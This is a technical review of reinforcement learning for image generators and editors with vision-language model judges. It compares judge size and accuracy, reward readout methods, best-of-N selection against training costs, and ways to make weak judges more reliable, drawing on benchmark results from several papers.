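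The generator may also have learned general layout habits that work for any object. Bhatnagar tested when RL affects the picture, using 33 prompts on which it helped a lot. When the RL version drew the first 8 of the 40 steps and the base generator finished the image, 89% of the gain remained. When the base generator went first and the RL version finished, only 30% remained. The early steps set the coarse arrangement, before the details of any object are visible. The RL version also draws smaller objects, which cover 17% of the image on average instead of 30%. A habit of placing smaller objects in the requested arrangement would help with crowns as much as with dogs. I think this helps explain how the gain carried over and is no reason to dismiss it, but it suggests the gain may not extend to scenes that need a different kind of layout.

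Evidence on more varied scenes is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested their generator on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in the training prompts, and found that training raised its score for object positions from 0.285 to 0.545. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of training to another generator, FLUX.1-dev, using the GenEval reward. Its score rose from 0.769 to 0.851 on short prompts about simple relations between objects, but fell from 0.758 to 0.577 on long versions of those prompts.

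When Tang and colleagues used a reward model built for complicated layouts instead, the score on the long prompts rose to 0.845. They also trained on longer prompts in that run, so the better judge may explain only part of the increase. Either way, a developer who trains on a narrow reward should test the generator on prompts that are longer than the training prompts and worded differently.

### FLUX.1-dev, lettering and larger samples

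Bhatnagar repeated the main comparison with FLUX.1-dev and a public RL version of it that was also trained on the GenEval reward. A single image from the base model was correct for 46.0% of prompts, the VLM's pick from 16 base images for 62.1%, and a single image from the RL version for 70.3%. Most of the gap between the VLM's pick and the RL image again came from position prompts, and the VLM grader alone again showed no gap. No person has checked these images, so the true gap is uncertain.

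The result was different for rendering text because the reward was also good at selecting images. The reward came from a program that reads the text in an image and compares it with the requested words. The base generator drew the right text in 32.8% of its images, and a version trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on this reward did so in 57.5%. When the reward selected the best of several base images, it needed fewer than six to match a single image from the RL-trained generator. The general VLM judge did not match it even when selecting from 32.

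These figures come from a VLM that read the finished images, and no humans compared the two methods. They measure whether the words are correct, not whether the letters are well formed. Still, when a reliable checker exists, selecting from a modest number of images can replace training.

The comparison changes if the developer also selects from the trained generator's images. In Bhatnagar's data, the RL version stayed ahead when a perfect picker chose from 32 images from each generator, but its lead was 11.8 points, down from 26.8 with one image each. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found that the lead can reverse on harder prompts. On GenEval 2, the official Flow-GRPO version scored 0.235 with one image, compared with 0.180 for the base generator. With the best of 128 images, the base generator led 0.685 to 0.666.

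In these tests the same VLM score picked the images and measured the result, so the picker was perfect by that measure. The reversal also appeared when one VLM picked and another scored, though the two may share errors. Wang and Ying attribute the reversal to the shape of the score distribution. RL improves the typical image but can make excellent ones rarer, and picking the best of a large sample depends on those rare images. On lettering, the trained generator's lead shrank with larger samples but did not reverse.

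Bhatnagar also found that RL reduced variety. The effective number of clearly different pictures in a set of 32 images for one prompt was 4.3 for the base generator and 3.1 for the RL version. This matters to users who want several distinct images to choose from.

### What each approach costs

Both generators take 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, and the VLM picker adds only 0.04 seconds. Selecting from 16 images therefore takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, about 16 times as long as drawing one RL image. Training has a large cost at the start but adds nothing to each image. The number of prompts after which it becomes cheaper is

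training time / (time for best-of-16 − time for one image)

Training that takes 1,000 GPU-hours would break even after roughly 134,000 prompts (3.6 million seconds divided by about 27 seconds per prompt). The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that the GenEval model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which raises the figure to 267,000. A newer method reaches the same GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster H100 processors. By Bhatnagar's estimate, it would break even after about 36,000 prompts.

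Stopping weak candidates early reduces the compute needed for selection. In one setting, the picker looked at previews after 16 of the 40 steps and the generator finished only the best two, which matched the accuracy of full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute. Bhatnagar chose that setting after seeing the test results, so it may do less well on other prompts. Compared with this setting, 1,000 GPU-hours of training would take about 270,000 prompts to save as much compute as it used, instead of 134,000.

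## Training generators with judges of different size and accuracy

If a judge's skill limits what a generator can learn, changing only the judge should change how good the generator becomes. In Zhang and colleagues' small test, the larger judge improved the generator and the smaller one made it worse. Results from larger tests are mixed. Bigger judges produced better generators in some, but in others a VLM with 32 or 72 billion parameters did worse as a judge than one with 7 or 8 billion.

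### Experiments in which the larger or newer judge won

In *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small generator from 2022, with four VLMs as judges. Their method, CompGen, starts from a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model turns the graph into a prompt, and a program turns it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a squirrel and whether the squirrel wears a leather jacket. The reward is the average probability that the VLM assigns to "yes". They trained the generator with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, shifting the emphasis from simple graphs to complicated ones.

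The generator averaged 54.9% on five benchmarks before training. It reached 57.2% with InstructBLIP as the judge, 60.6% with CLIP-FlanT5-XXL, 64.4% with LLaVA-v1.5-13B and 66.6% with LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Both LLaVA models have 13 billion parameters, so the 2.2-point difference between their results must come from something other than size, such as the newer model's training.

The gain with InstructBLIP is doubtful. About four fifths of it comes from one benchmark, T2I-CompBench, where the score rose from 29.9% to 39.2%, higher than with any other judge. The GenEval score didn't change, and the TIFA score fell from 78.7% to 76.3%. T2I-CompBench's automatic score relies partly on BLIP, an earlier model from InstructBLIP's family, so the generator may have learned to draw pictures that both models misread.

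In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that judge size can matter, because people scored the results. They fine-tuned five VLMs from one family on preference data and used each to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. The judge compared each new image with a reference chosen from the best of up to 16 images the same generator had made earlier. The reward was the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the new image was better.

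Their training method, reward feedback learning, calculates how small changes to the generator's weights would change the judge's score, then moves the weights in the direction that raises it. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare scores within a group. The table gives the judges' accuracy on preference pairs from other datasets, and people's ratings, out of 100, of how well the trained generators followed 240 prompts.

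| Judge | Judge's accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Every judge produced some gain, although with 240 prompts a difference of about a point may be noise. The smallest judge produced more than half of the largest judge's gain for FLUX, but only 7% of it for Seedream.

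Wu and colleagues also used the judges without training the generator, by repeatedly keeping the most promising of several partly finished images. With the two smallest judges, this worked slightly better for Seedream than training did (75.1 and 76.3, compared with 74.9 and 75.3). With the largest judge, training did much better (84.8, compared with 80.5). A developer with a weak judge may therefore gain little from training the generator instead of selecting images this way.

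*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary VLM with no extra training as the judge. The reward measured how likely the VLM was to produce the prompt as a description of the image. The generator Z-Image was trained separately with the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL as judges. Gemini 3 Flash then compared each trained generator's images with the original generator's on 2,000 long prompts. With the larger judge, Gemini rated the trained generator's image better on 61.5% of prompts and the original's better on 34.7%, a net advantage of 26.8 percentage points for the trained generator. With the smaller judge, the net advantage was 18.3 points.

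Part of that difference may come from the wording of the training prompts rather than from visual skill. The 32-billion-parameter model had written the prompts by describing photographs, so the smaller judge had to score prompts in another model's wording. The researchers say that the judge and the prompt writer should match. The generator trained with the smaller judge scored slightly higher on one public test, the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, with 89.1 against 88.5.

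### Experiments in which a small trained judge won

The results differ for image editing. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the editor OmniGen2 using the Flow-GRPO method and several judges. One judge was their own EditScore-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on scores from GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each judge gave a higher score to the edit that people preferred, and how the trained editors scored on GEdit-Bench (out of 10) and ImgEdit (out of 5).

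| Judge | Agreement with people | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four scores | 72.7% | 6.68 | 3.63 |

An agreement rate below 50% doesn't mean that Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred bad edits, because the measure counts equal scores as errors.

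In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the 72-billion-parameter VLM improved the editor on both benchmarks. These figures support a milder claim than their conclusion that even the largest open VLMs fail to provide an effective signal. On ImgEdit, the VLM achieved most of the trained judge's gain. On GEdit-Bench, the trained judge was clearly better, with a lead of 0.28 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.45, from resampling the test items). The interval does not account for variation between training runs.

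Zhao and colleagues compared general VLMs with fine-tuned judges on both image editing and generation. They trained Qwen-Image-Edit for 150 steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600. As judges, they used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and 8-billion-parameter models that they had fine-tuned for each task. A judge's error is the average distance between its scores and people's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

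| Judge | Error on edits | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit | Error on generated images | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.54 | 4.35 | – | 0.52 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 7.69 | 4.36 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.90 | 7.65 | 4.28 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 85.9 |
| Trained 8B judge | 0.62 | 7.84 | 4.42 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 87.2 |

For editing, the 32-billion-parameter judge was slightly less accurate than the 8-billion one and produced a slightly worse editor, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that scaling up a general VLM doesn't guarantee a better reward. The trained judge was the most accurate and produced the best editor. Editor quality thus rose with judge accuracy, as it roughly did in Luo and colleagues' results, though judge size predicted neither. The differences are small. On ImgEdit, the editor trained with the 32-billion judge scored only 0.07 points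 below the one trained with the 8-billion judge.

Training a judge on its task can outweigh a very large difference in size. Tang and colleagues trained SpatialScore, their judge of spatial layouts, on 80,000 pairs of images. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a prompt and then altered one or more of its spatial relations, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same generator drew both versions so that the images would differ mainly in layout, and people removed the faulty pairs.

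On 365 test pairs made in a similar way, the 7-billion-parameter SpatialScore chose the correct image 95.8% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 89.1%, compared with 76.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Tang and colleagues also report that SpatialScore beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 95.1%, but the difference is only about three pairs. The test also favours SpatialScore because the pairs resemble its training data. The results still indicate that a small open judge can match a leading commercial model on one narrow skill after less than a day of training on eight graphics processors.

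These results are compatible with *RewardDance*. Wu and colleagues trained all five of their judges on preference data before comparing them, so the larger ones had both more capacity and training for the task. When Luo and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges, the larger ones also did better. A single score from the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of EditScore agreed with people 65.9%, 68.0% and 70.3% of the time. Size seems to help among judges with the same training, but a large judge without that training can do worse than a small one with it.

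### How the score is read out

Task training can't explain why plain Qwen3-VL worked so well in *PromptEcho*. Much of the answer seems to be the way the researchers extracted a reward from it. A developer can ask a VLM for a written score, take the probability that it would answer "yes" to a question, or, as Liu and colleagues did, measure the likelihood of the prompt:

reward = average of log(probability of each word, given the image and the words before it)

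Suppose a 300-word prompt asks for three apples. The VLM gives the word "three" a probability of 0.8 when the picture shows three apples and 0.1 when it shows four. If nothing else changes, the two rewards differ by (ln 0.8 − ln 0.1) / 300, or about 0.007. This small difference still ranks the correct picture first, whereas a written score out of 10 would probably be the same for both.

When Liu and colleagues asked the same 32-billion-parameter VLM for written scores instead, the net advantage fell from 26.8 points to −3.3. The VLM often gave every image for a prompt the same score, which left nothing to learn from those images. Gemini judged 40.8% of comparisons with the original generator to be ties, compared with 3.8% for the likelihood reward, which suggests that training on written scores hardly changed the generator.

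Written scores sometimes work. Zhao and colleagues' judges graded images from 1 to 5, and training with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.52 to 0.70 on GenEval. In *PromptEcho*, written scores from the same VLM raised Z-Image only from 0.75 to 0.76. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the weaker generator, may have gained more because its images for a given prompt varied more, so even a coarse score could separate them. The two groups also used different prompts and training methods. Some of Zhao and colleagues' gain may have been easy to obtain, since their starting score of 0.52 is well below the 0.63 that *Flow-GRPO* reports for the same generator.

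Finer-grained rewards can also fail. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit with rewards taken from the output probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and its score on GEdit-Bench fell from 7.54 to 4.06. But the group that introduced this method had used it to train their own version of Qwen-Image-Edit, which scored 7.76 in the same comparison, so something else in the setup must have contributed to the drop.

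In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same VLM with several kinds of readout and tested how well each version judged whether generated videos matched their prompts. The version that used the probability of "yes" gave many videos identical scores, and its accuracy on videos from unfamiliar generators was 31.4%. A version that combined information from several layers of the network reached 60.3%. The two versions were much closer when judging deformed bodies and impossible physics, at 78.5% and 80.1%.

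In *RewardDance*, how the score was read from the judge mattered less. An 8-billion-parameter judge with an added output layer that produced a score directly brought FLUX to 70.8 and Seedream to 80.7. Using the judge's probability of answering "yes" as the score, and giving it a reference image, raised those results to 73.0 and 81.6. Training the judge to explain its verdicts raised Seedream to 83.6, closing more than half of the gap to the 84.8 reached with the 26-billion-parameter judge.

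The questions the judge answers also matter. With LLaVA-v1.6-13B as the judge, CompGen reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 61.4% using VQAScore, an older method that asks a single question about the whole prompt, and 66.6% using separate questions about each object, number, attribute and relation. The two runs may differ in other ways, but the gap is about as large as the one between some of the judges.

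### What a judge's accuracy leaves out

A judge's accuracy predicts the trained generator's performance better than the judge's size does, but accuracy alone is not enough to predict it. In Zhao and colleagues' generation experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B's scores were closer to people's scores than Qwen3-VL-8B's were, with an error of 0.54 compared with 0.63. But the generator trained with the 32B judge did worse on three of five benchmarks, including GenEval.

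Average error may be the wrong measure. It includes error from scoring every image too high by the same amount, which does no harm under GRPO. A judge with an error of only 0.3 could also still rank the images for a single prompt in the wrong order.

*SoliReward* offers a cleaner example, because its judges had almost the same accuracy. People marked individual videos as passing or failing. Lian and colleagues trained one judge only on pairs of a passing and a failing video. For another, they added pairs of passing videos, which taught it to give passing videos similar scores. A third also had to classify each video as passing or failing. All three were right about 78% of the time. The researchers then used each judge to train the generator HunyuanVideo and measured the results with two automatic scores.

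| Judge's training | Human figures | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Good-bad pairs | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Good-bad and good-good pairs | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| Both kinds of pair, plus pass-or-fail training | 0.883 | 0.12 |

Adding the good-good pairs narrowed the spread of scores among good videos and improved the generator. Adding the pass-or-fail training shrank the gap between good and bad videos from 3.72 to 2.97 points and made the generator worse. Generators therefore seem to improve more when the judge scores good outputs well above bad ones without exaggerating the differences among good ones.

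Luo and colleagues attribute a smaller effect to the spread of scores. An editor trained with a judge that had learned from GPT-4.1's labels scored 0.08 points higher than one trained with a judge that had learned from the labels of GPT-5, which is more accurate. This is weak evidence for preferring GPT-4.1, since the margin of error in their main comparison was about 0.17 points.

The motion-quality score in the table comes from VideoAlign, another video judge. When Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on VideoAlign's score, it reached 0.16 on that score, compared with 0.33 when they trained it on their best judge. A generator can thus score higher with one judge after training on another, possibly because the other judge's comparisons are more useful during training.

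Lian and colleagues also mention that their judge improved as they enlarged it from 1 to 8 billion parameters, with diminishing returns at 14 billion. They don't say whether they mean the judge's accuracy or the quality of the videos, so this is weak evidence about how large a judge a generator needs.

### Who scored the trained generators

Most of these results rely on models to score the trained generators, and some of those models are closely related to the judge. GPT-4.1 labelled the data for EditScore-7B and also scored the edits on GEdit-Bench, which could favour EditScore-7B over Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 rescore some of their editors, and the ranking stayed the same. But that check only compared two versions of EditScore, so it doesn't test EditScore-7B's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

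The paper also reports measures that involve no VLM judge. On the EmuEdit benchmark, one measure of similarity to the original picture rose from 0.822 to 0.870 with EditScore-7B and fell to 0.814 with the 72-billion-parameter VLM. Measures of similarity to the original also reward an editor for changing too little. The measure that compares the result with a description of the intended picture stayed between 0.309 and 0.312 with every judge.

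The largest gain Tang and colleagues report, from 2.18 to 7.81, is in SpatialScore's ratings of a generator they trained to score well on SpatialScore. Their gains on outside tests are smaller but more convincing. On DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, FLUX.1-dev rose from 82.9 to 85.0. The scorer for DPG-Bench is an older question-answering model that was not used to train SpatialScore.

*PromptEcho* used a Qwen judge and a Gemini scorer, but using a scorer from another company removes only some of the doubt, because Bhatnagar found that VLMs from different families tend to miss the same faults. How much a larger judge appears to help also depends on the measure. In Gemini's comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter judge produced about two thirds of the 32-billion-parameter judge's gain. On GenEval, which uses an object detector, it raised Z-Image's score by 0.02, less than a third of the 0.07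 gain from the larger judge.

Liu and colleagues trained a poster generator with the likelihood of the requested text as the reward, and the share of posters with completely correct text rose from 68% to 75%. The posters may well contain fewer wrong words, but the increase is weak evidence about whether characters are missing strokes. The scorer, Qwen3.5-Plus, comes from the same family as the judge, and VLMs that read text often miss malformed characters. Liu and colleagues also say their reward may fail to detect subtle text errors.

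Among these experiments, only *RewardDance* reports human scores for generators trained with judges of different sizes. People scored both its images and its videos. When they compared clips from the video generator Seedance before and after training, the trained version's wins exceeded its losses by 28% of all comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter judge and by 49% with a 26-billion-parameter one. The main finding on judge size therefore doesn't depend on one VLM agreeing with another. Human judgments also support the claim that small trained judges are more accurate than large general ones, but the evidence that they produce better generators comes from automatic scores.

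### The same judge with different generators

A stronger generator has fewer mistakes left to correct, so the same judge might improve it less. Each row of the table compares two generators trained with the same judge. The scales differ between experiments, so only gains within a row are comparable.

| Judge | Lower-scoring generator | Gain | Higher-scoring generator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
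| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (54.9) | 11.7 | SimpleAR (63.7) | 7.6 |
| EditScore-7B | FLUX.1 Kontext (6.15) | 0.72 | OmniGen2 (6.28) | 0.40 |
| *RewardDance*, 1 billion | FLUX.1-dev (67.0) | 3.7 | Seedream 3.0 (74.1) | 0.8 |
| *RewardDance*, 26 billion | FLUX.1-dev (67.0) | 6.6 | Seedream 3.0 (74.1) | 10.7 |

The first three rows fit the expectation, but one of the two editors gained nearly twice as much as the other despite starting at almost the same level. Something other than the starting score must matter, such as the generator's design or how much it had already been trained.

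In the *RewardDance* rows, which are the most informative, the weak judge helped FLUX more, while the strong judge helped Seedream more. This would make sense if only the strong judge could detect many of Seedream's remaining mistakes. However, FLUX and Seedream differ in many other ways. The judge also compared each generator's images with references from the same generator, so Seedream's images had to beat stronger references.

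Comparing generators from the same family avoids some of these problems. Wu and colleagues also trained Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the full model's parameters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the Lite version's score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, and the full version's by 3.2 points, from 81.6 to 84.8. They conclude that larger generators need larger judges to perform as well as they can. Two generators and one change of judge are weak evidence for a general rule, but the theory of judge errors would predict a larger gain for a generator whose remaining faults are harder to see.

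None of these seven papers trains a series of steadily stronger generators with one fixed judge. Their comparisons also don't establish whether a weaker judge limits how good a generator becomes or only slows its improvement, because they don't show where training would have ended. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, stopped after a fixed number of steps, when the generators with weaker judges might still have been improving. With the best judge, CompGen's GenEval score peaked after about 500 steps and then gradually declined. Similar curves for the weaker judges, based on people's scores of the images, would show whether those generators peak lower or only later.

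A direct test could take four versions of one generator, from weak to strong, and train each version separately with each of three judges until people saw no further improvement. Before each run, researchers would measure J for every skill on that version's own images, to see whether J predicted the result. Liu and colleagues took about 100 hours on 32 graphics processors to train Z-Image once, so twelve runs of that length would need roughly 38,000 processor-hours. Runs that continued until improvement stopped would probably need more.

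## Ways to make a weak judge more reliable

Developers can often get better verdicts from a weak judge. The usual methods are to give the judge smaller tasks, ask it more than once, or check it against a different kind of judge. Each method removes only some errors, and most need many more judge calls per image.

### Marking the evidence on the image

*GenOlympiad* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap VLM from 2025, as its judge. The judge agreed with people on 80 of 117 hard questions about generated images (68.4%) when it answered directly, and on 107 (91.5%) when it first marked the evidence on the image and a program then worked out the answer.

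One task asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. Since 23 sixes make only 138, nearly every die has to show a five or a six. Claude Opus 5 wrote a grading program for each task in advance. The program for this one starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. An image that fails any of these scores zero.

The VLM then draws a box around each die, checks the boxes and redraws any that don't fit. For every die, a file records the size and position of the box and the number on the die. An ordinary script counts the entries and adds up the numbers. Suppose the generator has drawn sixteen sixes, six fives and a four. The file has 23 entries with a total of 130, so the image passes on the count but fails on the sum. It gets no credit under strict scoring and partial credit under relaxed scoring.

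The VLM only has to find each die and read one number at a time, without counting or adding. Other tasks need different marks. For a compass needle that should point at the setting sun, the VLM extends the needle with a line and outlines the sun, and the program checks whether the line meets the outline.

To test the whole procedure, 41 recruited annotators answered 365 easy and hard questions about images from five generators, with three people per question.

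| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 174 | 13 |
| People fail | 4 | 174 |

Pooled across all prompts, the true pass rate is 93% and the false pass rate is 2.2%, which gives a J of 0.91. The annotators answered the same questions as the VLM, and the same program turned both sets of answers into verdicts. If a program misinterpreted its prompt, both verdicts would be wrong and the comparison wouldn't show it.

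Most of the remaining errors are false rejections, and the dice example suggests why. If the VLM reads each die correctly 99% of the time, it reads all 23 correctly only 79% of the time, so it would reject about a fifth of the correct images. A wrong image passes only if the misreadings bring the total to 131. False rejections are better than false acceptances when the skill is one the generator rarely gets right.

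Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the much newer GPT-5.6 changed only 3.3% of the answers. The two models may share some mistakes, but the judge's strength seems to matter much less once the task is broken into small steps.

These tasks are much harder for the generators than for the judge. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model in the test, passes 23.9% of its graded tasks, and no other image model passes more than 15.1% unless a language model rewrites the prompt. So for requirements that a VLM can mark and a program can check, a weak judge can grade images well beyond what current generators can reliably draw.

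Training a generator with this judge would take an average of 59.5 VLM calls per image, or about 18 million calls for the roughly 300,000 images graded in the *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* run. Each training prompt would also need its own grading program, although the developer could reuse it for every image made from that prompt. Strict scoring would give a weak generator almost nothing to learn from, so partial credit would help. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passes 1% of the tasks, so at most 15% of its groups of 16 images would contain any passing image.

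Some images can't be graded because the objects are tiny, overlap heavily or blend into the background. The benchmark drops these tasks, and it drops more of them for weaker generators (the correlation between the drop rate and the strict score is −0.92), which may make weak generators look better than they are. In training, the developer would have to decide what reward to give an ungradable image. If it counts as a failure, the generator learns to draw large, widely spaced objects even when the prompt specifies a heap. If the developer discards it, the generator gets no penalty for making a picture too muddled to grade.

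### Checklists written for each prompt

Splitting the prompt into a list of requirements also gives the judge smaller tasks, but takes fewer resources. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write the list and grade the images. The model proposes criteria several times, with the aspects to consider shuffled each time so that it doesn't favour those at the top. It then picks the ten most important criteria. For each image, it marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share that are met.

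Averaging the judge's verdicts on each requirement keeps a single mistake from failing a correct image with a long prompt. If the judge is right on each of ten requirements 95% of the time, a fully correct image scores 0.95 on average and an image with one wrong detail scores 0.86, though individual scores are noisy. The drawback is that a trivial detail counts as much as the main subject.

Feng and colleagues had people check 1,000 criteria, ten for each of 100 prompts. The checkers found 98.1% of the criteria consistent with the prompt and agreed with o4-mini's verdicts 94.8% of the time. If the inconsistent criteria were spread evenly, about one prompt in six would have at least one. An inconsistent criterion is a systematic error because it applies to every image for its prompt, and it can push the generator towards something the prompt didn't ask for.

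A checklist doesn't improve the judge's eyesight. The next table shows GenEval scores, in percent, before and after training with this reward.

| Generator | Overall, before | Overall, after | Counting, before | Counting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.4 | 60.1 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| Based on Phi3-3.8B | 76.2 | 84.7 | 45.6 | 61.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2 | 89.7 | 75.3 | 84.4 |
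| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 90.9 | 71.3 | 85.6 |

The smallest generator improved overall but not at counting. According to Feng and colleagues, the judge, o4-mini, miscounts objects in poor pictures, such as tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. The generator's size can't be the whole explanation, because another reward raised the generator's counting score to 29.7%. So a judge can also be too weak to supervise a generator that draws badly.

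The checklist reward beat six others on overall GenEval scores with all four generators. But most of the others used much smaller models than o4-mini, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checklist and how much from a more capable judge.

*WeLM-Image* also writes its checklists before the generator produces any images and reuses them for every image, so that all the images for a prompt are judged by the same standard. Its judge grades the whole group in a single call, which makes small differences easier to notice and avoids variation between calls. The judge also gives evidence for each verdict. The developers track pass rates separately for each type of requirement, because the average could rise with better colours while counting stayed poor.

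### Describing an edit before scoring it

For image editing, the judge can describe what changed before it gives a score. Zhao and colleagues label training data this way. One VLM describes the differences between the original and edited pictures, starting with obvious changes and then covering details such as number, shape, texture and position. An evaluator then receives this description, both pictures and the instruction. It gives one score from 1 to 5 for how well the edit carries out the instruction and another for how well it leaves everything else alone.

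This should help most with small unintended changes, such as a cup that moves when the editor recolours a chair. The benefit depends entirely on the first description, so if that leaves out the cup, the evaluator is likely to miss the change too.

To avoid the extra calls during RL, Zhao and colleagues used the resulting scores to train an 8-billion-parameter judge, which then grades edits without a report. Training reduced the judge's average error on the 1-to-5 scale from 0.66 to 0.53 for carrying out the instruction, and from 1.12 to 0.73 for leaving everything else alone. A list of differences should help most with the second, where the error fell further, but ordinary training on 370,000 examples might have produced some of the same gain. Zhao and colleagues did not compare labels made with and without the report.

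The method for generated images raises a similar doubt, because its 8-billion-parameter judge learned from the scores of a larger model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, which Qwen3-VL used to score the images.

| Average error | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no checklist | 0.60 | 0.52 |
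| Trained 8B judge | 0.45 | 0.57 |

When the large model that wrote the small judge's labels works without a checklist, the small judge is much more accurate than it on easy prompts. The small judge is slightly less accurate on hard prompts, which have more complicated instructions and should benefit most from a checklist. The test has only 250 images, so the gap on hard prompts may be chance. Still, a small judge may not fully learn to check a long list of requirements just by copying the final scores.

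### Separate judges for separate faults

None of these methods helps much if the judge can't detect the fault even when shown where to look. To catch malformed letters, *WeLM-Image* uses a model trained to recognise missing and extra strokes, distortion, blur and misalignment in Chinese and English characters. Its judge of natural appearance checks for signs such as plastic-looking textures and repeated tiny patterns.

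A weak VLM can help train its replacement, as it did with the detector for deformed structures. When the developers gave a VLM the broad category of deformity in a picture, it could usually locate and explain the fault. They trained the detector on these explanations and needed only a modest number of labelled images.

The aesthetics judge started as a model that compares two pictures for the same prompt. The developers had it compare each picture with several others, combined the results into one score, and trained a second model to predict that score from the picture alone. The comparisons happen before RL, when time matters less, and scoring a picture during RL takes only one call to the second model.

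Using separate judges raises the problem of how to combine their scores. If aesthetics scores vary by two points within a group of pictures and lettering scores by half a point, a plain sum mostly reflects aesthetics. *WeLM-Image* therefore puts each judge's scores on a common scale within the group before adding them, and gives lettering more weight for prompts about typography. But if all the pictures have equally good lettering, the rescaling makes small random differences in the lettering judge's scores look as large as real differences in the other judges' scores.

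Adding scores also lets a generator make up for failing at one thing by doing another very well. Zhao and colleagues first gave equal weight to carrying out an edit and preserving the rest of the picture. The editor learned to return the original almost untouched, and its score on GEdit-Bench fell from 7.54 to 1.06. They then changed the reward to

execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a clumsy but real edit scores 0.5 for execution and 0.25 for consistency, while an untouched picture scores 0 and 1. The equal-weight reward gives the real edit 0.375 and the untouched picture 0.5. The new reward gives them 0.35 and 0. *WeLM-Image* also multiplies by the score for following the instruction in its editing reward.

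Even a good specialist judge can leave a loophole. For prompts where lettering is optional, the lettering judge in *WeLM-Image* penalises faulty text but not missing text, so a generator that often gets letters wrong could raise its reward by leaving signs blank. The editing reward also has no penalty for checklist items that the judge can't assess, so a generator could avoid a penalty by hiding a difficult detail. I don't know of evidence that either has happened, but both would be easy to look for in the images.

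The larger drawback is that each specialist judge needs examples of the kind of fault it is meant to detect. If the developers haven't thought of a fault, they won't have trained a judge to detect it.

### Averaging several scores

The simplest method is to ask the same judge several times and average its scores. Luo and colleagues did this with EditScore, their judge of image edits, which writes out its reasons before giving a score from 0 to 25. Each run produces somewhat different reasons and often a different score. The table shows how often EditScore gave the higher score to the edit that people preferred, and how many edits it could score per second on four H100 processors.

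| Judge | Scores averaged | Agreement with people | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 65.9% | 37.8 |
| 7 billion | 2 | 71.4% | 26.3 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 72.7% | 16.2 |
| 72 billion | 1 | 70.3% | 3.9 |
| 72 billion | 4 | 76.3% | 1.6 |

Averaging four scores from the small judge is more accurate than using one score from the large judge, and about four times as fast. Getting four scores takes much less than four times as long as getting one, because the judge processes the images and instructions only once. Averaging also produced a better editor in the RL experiments, where scoring took about a fifth of each training step.

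Part of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties, which the agreement measure counts as errors. Two averages are less likely to be equal than two whole numbers. That would explain why about four fifths of the small judge's gain came from the second score, and why agreement on making portraits more attractive rose from 28.4% to 56.9%. A judge that guessed and never gave equal scores would be right half the time, so 28.4% suggests a lot of ties. Luo and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the judge already had the knowledge it needed, but 56.9% is not far above guessing.

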